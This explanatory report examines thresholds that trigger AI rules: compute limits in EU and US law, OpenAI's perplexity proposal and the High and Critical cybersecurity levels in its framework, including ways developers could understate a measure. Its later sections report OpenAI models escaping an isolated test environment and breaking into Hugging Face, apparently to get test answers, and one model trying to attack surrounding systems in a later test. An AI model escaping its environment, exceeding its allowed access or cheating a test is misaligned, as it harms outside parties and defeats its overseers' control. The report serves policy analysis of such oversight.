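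In 2024, after COVID-19, WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations to add a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alarm. Spread alone is not enough to qualify, and *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), a report by the news agency MIA, lists a threat to the capacity of health systems among the conditions. The definition also requires serious social or economic disruption, or a high risk of it, and a need for a coordinated international response.

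According to South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, the amendments have been in force in most member states since 19 September 2025 and give WHO no new powers. The United States rejected them in July 2025 (ASCP, *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness*, 2025).

The 2009 virus would have been harder to classify under this definition. In early June, given the alarming reports from Mexican hospitals, an honest Director-General could have found a high risk that health systems would be overwhelmed. By the following spring, that finding would have been difficult to defend. The new level comes closer to measuring what governments care about, but "high risk" is a judgement, and outsiders will find it harder to check than a count of countries with outbreaks.

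## Training compute and perplexity as triggers for AI rules

Lawmakers who wanted a trigger for AI rules had to choose, as WHO's member states did, between a number that outsiders can check and a judgement about danger. The European Union, California and New York all chose a number, the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model, or "training compute". It is measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a different number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

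### Why regulators count operations

A language model contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on text split into short pieces called tokens, adjusting the parameters until the model gets good at predicting the next token. Models are generally more capable when they have more parameters or train on more text, and both increase training compute. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it uses compute partly because it combines model size and data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, though it calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

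Another advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because they have to reserve chips in advance. No one can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, and by then the developer has spent the money and wants to release it.

Compute is also hard to hide. The Commission's worked examples assume that an H100, a common AI chip, can do just under 10^15 operations a second and achieves about half of that in practice. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take 8,000 chips about a month. Buying or renting those chips and paying for the electricity leaves records that an inspector can compare with the developer's figure. There are far fewer such records for checking a bank's estimate of a borrower's risk.

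### Estimating a model's training compute

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Here is the result for two models:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
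|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Under | Under |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Over | Under |

The two models trained on nearly the same amount of text, so almost all of the difference comes from their size. The Austrian regulator RTR also put Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

A developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. That share is the easiest figure to understate. A developer that assumes 40% when the truth is 50% will report a fifth too little. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be within 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 could have taken anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 10.4 × 10^24, and the upper figure is over the EU threshold.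 The Commission expects developers to use their best judgement and write down their assumptions, so a deliberately low guess would leave some evidence.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. Under the lower one, the Commission normally treats a model as "general-purpose" if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The threshold is only a guide, so a model that took 10^24 operations but can only transcribe speech does not qualify, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold does. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the draft had put the figure at 10^22. The Commission gave its reason for the change in the text, which matters because raising a threshold tenfold can be a way to exempt particular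 companies. It said that several of the small models it had used as examples came from universities and non-profits, and were not typical of what the Act should cover.

The higher threshold triggers heavier duties, which apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act links this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to establish directly, so the Act presumes that a model has them if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The provider (usually the developer that puts the model on the market) must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

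Providers should estimate their compute before the main training run starts. If they learn that a model will exceed the compute threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. They can argue in the notification that their model is an exception, but they must support this with actual or forecast test results. The Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason, because a model with safeguards still has the underlying risk.

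This exception route has a better default than the one for heart transplants, which gives patients the higher priority before any review. An AI provider must meet the heavier duties from the moment its model crosses the threshold until the Commission accepts its argument for an exception, so it gains nothing in the meantime by submitting a weak argument. If the facts behind an accepted argument later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

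According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it is as capable or influential as the most advanced ones, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This is the main protection against a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but it depends on somebody noticing the model.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems in July, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), it did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

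California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and other material changes. Its heavier duties, such as following a published safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. The 405-billion-parameter model in the table would therefore face the EU's heavier duties but fall outside both state laws.

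### When another company modifies the model

Many companies build on models that others have trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The number of parameters usually stays the same, so a third of the compute means about a third of the tokens. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that is 5.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

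A company could therefore train that model for another 10^25 operations, the Act's own threshold, without becoming its provider under this test. If the original developer did the same work, the Commission would treat it as part of the same model, and the developer's duties would cover it. Two companies could try to exploit this difference by splitting the work, although the guidelines also treat work done on the original provider's behalf as part of the same model.

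The test is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that whether a model has changed significantly should be assessed case by case. The Commission thinks few modifications are currently large enough to matter. A company might avoid the rule by splitting the work, but nobody has publicly shown one doing so.

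### How capability and compute come apart

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can gain abilities that would take far more computation to learn from ordinary text. Suppose training the large model took 4 × 10^25 operations and training the small one takes 5 × 10^24. The Commission does not count the large model's training towards the small model's total, so the small model is at half the EU threshold.

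The guidelines narrow this gap for developers that distil their own models by treating later versions by the same provider as part of the original model. A company that imitates somebody else's model is harder to catch. Developers have a good commercial reason to distil, since small models are cheaper to run, and there is no public evidence that any has done so to stay below a legal threshold.

Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, creates a more specific loophole because developers can leave out the compute used to generate it if they publish it. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model has the 405-billion-parameter model write 6 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion for training. Writing each token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × 405 billion × 6 trillion, or about 4.9 × 10^24 operations. The developer must count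 the discarded text too, which raises the total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If it published all 6 trillion tokens, it could exclude the compute used to write them, and the total would return to 6.3 × 10^24.

The Commission made this exception because public synthetic text can be impossible to distinguish from other public text. A developer could in theory use the exception to stay below the threshold, but it would also be giving its data to its rivals.

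A model can also improve after training if it uses more compute on each question. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when they write more steps. The training that teaches a model to do this counts towards its training compute, but the extra operations for each answer do not. The same model can therefore be much more capable for a customer who pays for longer reasoning. Developers built these models because they work better, and nothing on record suggests they were trying to avoid a rule.

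Ranking models by training compute can place a less capable model above a more capable one. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was the more capable model overall. Epoch thought OpenAI had got better returns from additional training after the main run, including training in reasoning, than from making the main run bigger. It expected the drop in training compute to be temporary.

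OpenAI does not publish its training compute, so Epoch had to estimate it. If the estimate is right, ranking the two models by compute puts them in the wrong order, but that doesn't show that OpenAI was gaming the threshold. Both models were probably well over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI would not have avoided any EU obligations by using less compute for the second.

Better training methods cause a slower drift. Suppose the computation needed for some dangerous ability halves every year (the real rate is uncertain). An ability that took 4 × 10^25 operations in 2023 would take 5 × 10^24 in 2026, so a model could have it and still fall under the EU line. Meanwhile, more developers can afford to go over the line with models that are no longer among the most advanced. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the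 industry expected tens of models to pass the line in the coming months.

This can happen without any gaming. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold to keep up with technology, and both experts and EU governments have urged it to, but Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to a change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. A higher threshold would relieve some companies of duties they already have, so it would matter whether the Commission chose it for technical reasons or because of which companies fell just below it.

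Finally, developers have some choice over which runs to count. The guidelines exclude safety tests, experiments that only informed the staff, failed attempts to generate data, and auxiliary models that grade answers during training. These exclusions are reasonable, but the developer decides how to label each run. If a project took 1.1 × 10^25 operations and the developer classes 2 × 10^24 of them as exploratory research, the reported total is 9 × 10^24.

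An inspector with the electricity bills could confirm that about 1.1 × 10^25 operations took place, but would need the developer's internal records to find out which ones shaped the final model. The argument that compute is hard to hide therefore applies much better to the total than to the share that went into the final model. There is no public case of a developer mislabelling runs to stay under a threshold, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

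### What perplexity measures

A base model has completed its main training run but has not yet been trained to chat or reason at length. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually followed.

A token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. The average loss per token is the log-perplexity, and raising e to that average gives the perplexity. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

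Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for perplexity as a shared measure of progress in an essay of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks new abilities mostly emerge as models get better at prediction, and that later training then brings those abilities out. The essay links OpenAI's scores to what its models could do (the conversion to perplexity is added here):

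| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown; OpenAI expects more major new abilities |

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. Code tends to be more predictable than prose, which probably helps explain the low scores.

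On 30 November, OpenAI proposed applying the idea across the industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. The post, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman co-wrote, according to Anews, calls for limits on how far AI surpasses people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. OpenAI considers perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for setting the thresholds. The conditions for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

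The proposal does not yet contain a usable trigger rule. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. His one example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the essay does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

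### What Pachocki concedes

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. A more efficient training method can lower a model's perplexity without increasing compute, so a perplexity threshold would catch the improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a personal comment in which a METR employee makes roughly this argument.

But perplexity misses much of the capability that models gain after the main training run. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. As thezvi reads OpenAI's graph, the score changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly. If the industry had set a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, nearly all of that progress would have been allowed.

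A developer close to a limit could exploit this by stopping its main training run and spending the money on later training instead. Progress from 2023 to 2025 shows that this method can produce large gains, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI was evading a perplexity limit, because none applied to it.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that he doesn't know which abilities will appear at 0.70. A first limit would therefore be partly a guess. That matters less if the limit is meant to make developers stop and check, but it would still be hard to argue for 0.70 over 0.72 when a company has a model at 0.71. thezvi also doubts how much of the link between perplexity and ability is causal, because nearly everything about these models improves over time.

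Some of any text is impossible to predict, so a model's prediction error can't fall below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. Suppose it is 0.60. A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.70 has removed half of its avoidable error, and one that improves from 0.70 to 0.65 has removed half of what was left. The second step is half as big on the scale but may be just as large a gain in ability. If so, evenly spaced thresholds would allow a larger gain in ability at each step than at the one before.

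According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind raised a different objection, that a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate. This matters less for a safety limit than it would for a quality mark for customers, because a model can be dangerous and still make many mistakes.

### The same text with two scores

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose that two models read the same passage and each has a total loss of 1,000 nats, which means that they predicted the passage equally well. The first model's developer split it into 400 tokens and the second's into 500:

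| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 1,000 nats | 1,000 nats |
| Tokens | 400 | 500 |
| Loss per token | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Perplexity | 12.2 | 7.4 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a perplexity of 10, only the first model would comply. A company could comply by switching to longer tokens, without making its model less capable.

Errors can also be unintentional. GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's published graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the graph's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, but thezvi doubts this.

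A common test could solve the token problem by dividing the total loss by the passage's length in bytes, the units in which computers store text. If the passage is 2,000 bytes long, both models score 0.5 nats per byte, or 0.72 in the more common unit, bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested using bits per byte when Microsoft published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its base model, MAI-2. Microsoft could compare its figure directly with OpenAI's only because both companies split text in the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set.

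The developers would also have to agree on the text. A test on OpenAI's code would favour models that had trained on similar code, and Pachocki himself considers code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. A developer trying to stay within a limit would want its model to do badly, whereas the usual worry about a test is that a model has already seen the answers. The developer could leave most code out of the main training run, take the test, and teach the model to program afterwards. A broad mixture of fresh text would make this harder, because the developer would have to weaken the model at almost everything.

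The rules would need to specify when in training the test takes place, because developers increasingly blend the main training run with later stages. They would also need to fix how much preceding text the model is given before each prediction, because more context usually makes prediction easier. Someone with no stake in the score would need to run the test, on the same model that the company goes on to develop. The industry could meet these requirements, but they would remove much of the simplicity that makes a single number attractive.

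### Using a crude number as a first filter

Compute is easiest to defend as a way of choosing which models to examine closely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers release 500 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and that a thorough examination costs €1 million and always finds the danger. Examining every model would cost €500 million. If a compute threshold selects 40 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, examining only those would cost €40 million and leave one dangerous model undetected. A regulator with a limited budget might reasonably accept that, especially if it can still designate the missed model once someone identifies it.

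A filter also gives developers less reason to cheat, because staying under it saves them only the cost and delay of some tests, whereas staying under a limit that halts development could be worth billions. The EU's rule falls between the two, because its duties are substantial but let a developer continue. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a halt, so it relies heavily on a number that reflects little of later training. This is presumably one reason OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside it.

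Perplexity could also serve as a filter. Developers might agree to send a model approaching 0.70 to outside testers before training it further, without presuming it is dangerous. This would fit Pachocki's request that developers settle how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them.

Any filter can miss dangerous models because hardly anyone looks closely at those below its threshold. As training methods improve, more dangerous models will fall below the threshold, while more ordinary ones will exceed it. In the invented example, a threshold that nobody updates might flag 200 models, including only 5 of the 10 dangerous ones. The regulator would then spend five times as much to find about half as many dangerous models, so the case for a crude filter depends on somebody updating the threshold.

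## OpenAI's High and Critical cybersecurity levels

Most frontier safety frameworks define their thresholds in words rather than numbers such as training compute. OpenAI's framework describes two levels of cybersecurity capability, High and Critical, and in 2026 critics twice accused the company of ignoring the framework's requirements. In February they said it had skipped a safeguard required for High models. In July they said models it was testing appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

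### The wording of the two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy that the company first published in December 2023. It tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose them because it thinks each could lead to severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In general, a High ability makes a known kind of threat significantly worse, and a Critical one creates a new kind. For cybersecurity, the levels work like this:

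| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws | Builds "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attack strategies against well-defended targets from a broad goal |
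| What OpenAI must do | Apply strict security controls, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Halt development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people from doing harm with the model, and safeguards against misalignment to stop the model from doing harm of its own accord, for instance by deceiving its developers or getting around their controls.

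The definitions contain no numbers, so OpenAI's staff use automated tests as proxies. They decide in advance what score on each test would suggest that a model may have reached a level. They can then ask for expert studies, and the final classification is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Under the framework, testers should try hard to draw out the model's full abilities, using a version that hardly ever refuses, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

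Read literally, OpenAI's promise to halt lasts only until it has specified standards for Critical, which it could do by writing a document. A stricter provision requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is still in development.

### Who decides, and what a rival can change

An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends a classification. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework follow the same process.

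No outsider has to approve OpenAI's classifications, whereas a bank that calculates its own risk scores at least needs a supervisor to approve its method. OpenAI admitted outside assessors in November 2026, but according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will initially study alignment and safeguards, so they will not take over the classification. Who classifies capabilities inside OpenAI is also in some doubt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

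The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if it first rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. To make the change, OpenAI must judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

The argument for this clause is that safeguards on one model prevent little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 10%. Weaker safeguards at OpenAI might then add only 0.2 percentage points, because most attackers would already be using the rival's model. That increase is small relative to 10%, but it equals a fifth of the original 1% risk. If several developers had such a clause, each could weaken its safeguards until they were only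 slightly better than those of the least careful developer.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its February report on GPT-5.3-Codex or in its August and September posts on Astra, the two models discussed below. But it does face the competitive pressure behind the clause. When OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, it said that pausing its own training had hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other labs applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

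Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers which dangerous models rivals have released and how they protect them. This less conspicuous provision may matter more in practice than the special clause, because a rival's release could lower the standard for safeguards without the public announcement that the clause requires.

### What the 2025 revision removed

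The 2023 version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped, saying they had played no operational part in its work. If OpenAI did nothing differently when a model moved from low to medium, dropping those levels removed no trigger rule, but the public lost a simple signal that a model was getting closer to High. OpenAI still publishes test results when it releases major models.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that models could manipulate people's views. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse. *Our updated Preparedness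 Framework* (2025) describes the whole revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

The reasoning is defensible, because political manipulation tends to work gradually and its effects are hard to measure. But OpenAI wrote the criteria in the same revision that removed the persuasion category, so they don't independently support the decision. After the change, no result on persuasion could require a response under the framework. Calling this gaming would require evidence that OpenAI expected a model to reach the old threshold, and OpenAI's published reasons contain none.

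### A High rating without proof

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out. A precautionary classification like this treats a model as over a threshold because nobody can show that it is under it.

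OpenAI based the decision on three tests. One used professional-level hacking puzzles, another asked the model to find and exploit flaws in web applications, and the last simulated attacks on a whole network. OpenAI considered success on all three necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required score on every test. It did no better than its predecessor on the puzzles and only slightly better on web applications (90% against 87%), but it completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, up from 8.

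An outside security firm, Irregular, tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI could have cited that result and the weaknesses in its own tests to argue against a High rating, but it still rated the model High.

Such caution makes sense when failing to guard a dangerous model would cost much more than guarding a harmless one. Suppose an unguarded dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm and safeguards cost $50 million. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%, since 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. A developer might therefore be right to add safeguards even if it believes its model is probably safe.

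Precaution also removes the incentive for weak testing. A developer that tests half-heartedly can rule out less, so it should end up with more safeguards. This works only if the developer applies the same caution to every question the safeguards depend on.

### Were safeguards against misalignment due?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with safeguards against misuse, including monitoring and identity checks for people who frequently used its riskier abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a High rating also required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have. The group alleged that releasing the model without them broke California's Senate Bill 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

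OpenAI had answered in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when High ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

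Both sides can find support in the framework's text, which lists risks in one column of a table and safeguards in another. For High, the risk column includes the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's controls, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI can argue that the safeguard addresses the risk beside it, so it is unnecessary when that risk is absent. Its critics can point out that the safeguards column states conditions where OpenAI wanted them, such as "for external deployment", and does not include autonomy among them.

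Another part of the framework supports the critics. It lists a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment. A lack of autonomy would then be a way to meet the requirement rather than an exemption from it, and OpenAI would have to support the argument with tests of long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies. A spokesperson told Nolan that the proxies showed no long-range autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed the result.

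The other evidence was mixed. US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI thought its network results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model failed multi-stage challenges in Irregular's tests, which is evidence against such autonomy. Long-range autonomy is also hard to separate from cyber capability, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate a whole cyber operation, and the framework's own example of long-range autonomy is a model that carries out a cyberattack without human direction.

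OpenAI therefore used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the cautious standard to both, the safeguards would have been required even on its own reading. It was not ready to provide them. It acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and so did not adequately protect against harm from that use.

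### A law that enforces the developer's own promises

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so this disagreement over wording became a possible breach of the law. According to Nolan, the frameworks must address catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also avoid misleading statements about their compliance, and penalties could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no finding on the allegation has become public.

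The developer still chooses what to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the duty as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and neither violating it nor lying about it. Such a law makes published promises more reliable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less and to keep their commitments vague, so that violations are easier to dispute.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and declared it to be its framework under SB 53. Its top tier for cybersecurity repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word but replaces the instruction to halt development with a general rule that OpenAI will not release a model unless it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The Preparedness Framework still contains the promise to halt. OpenAI (2026) called that document "the foundation" of its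 approach, and it includes practices that go beyond the law.

California may therefore find it harder to enforce the promise to halt than if OpenAI had named the older document. But OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, so a court might hold it to both. OpenAI also had good reason to write a new document, which has to satisfy European rules as well and covers risks outside the Preparedness Framework's tracked areas. One of these risks, harmful manipulation, has no defined tiers but overlaps with the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. None of this explains why the new document omits the halt clause, and OpenAI has given no public reason that would settle whether the omission was deliberate.

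### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several outside experts who thought the models appeared to have reached Critical.

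OpenAI's definition offers two ways to reach that level. The incident compares with them as follows:

| Part of the definition | What the incident showed |
|---|---|
| **Building exploits** | |
| Zero-day exploits | The models used at least one previously unknown flaw |
| "Of all severity levels" | Unclear |
| For many well-defended critical systems | Known victim: one outside company |
| Without human intervention | Yes, reportedly for days |
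| **Devising attacks** | |
| New strategies, carried out from start to finish | The attack succeeded; whether the strategy was new is open to argument |
| Against well-defended targets | Depends on how well defended Hugging Face was |
| Given only a broad goal | The models were taking a test and chose the target themselves |

Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he saw that the phrase "of all severity levels" left OpenAI room to disagree. The phrase might require evidence that a model can exploit the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. On that reading, a real attack could hardly ever prove that a model is Critical, because an attacker uses only the flaws it needs. OpenAI would have to run systematic tests to find out.

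However, the phrase applies only to building exploits. A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new attack strategy against well-defended targets, and the incident fits that description better. To deny that the incident qualifies, OpenAI would have to argue that Hugging Face was not well defended or that the strategy was not new. The framework doesn't define "well-defended" or "new" precisely enough to settle either question.

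OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the classification and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. On 7 August, OpenAI confirmed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical. The post gives no rating for the unreleased model. On 1 September, OpenAI called a different model, Astra, the first it had designated Critical. This implies that OpenAI had not designated the unreleased model Critical, but does not show whether it had assessed the model as below the threshold or had not classified it.

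The levels also don't measure how likely a model is to attack when nobody has asked it to, which mattered in this incident. OpenAI later built a test that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra has the higher level because it is more capable, but Sol was more likely to misbehave in that setting. A level based on ability alone cannot reflect that difference, just as WHO's pandemic phases did not measure how ill a virus made people.

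The incident also revived the February dispute. If long-range autonomy was the trigger for safeguards against misalignment, a model that attacked a company for days would seem to have met it. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. OpenAI did have some safeguards, with monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, but it acknowledged in August that it had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model could operate tools. The framework also doesn't specify whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment."

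In August, a multistate letter about the incident from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

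California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general's office accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the grounds as public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can pursue those claims without proving that any model reached Critical. The Midas Project had instead complained that OpenAI broke a promise in its own framework.

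### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. The company confirmed the level and released the model less than four weeks later:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused internal work with it that did not meet stricter security controls |
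| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and testing already met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused.

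OpenAI set out its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

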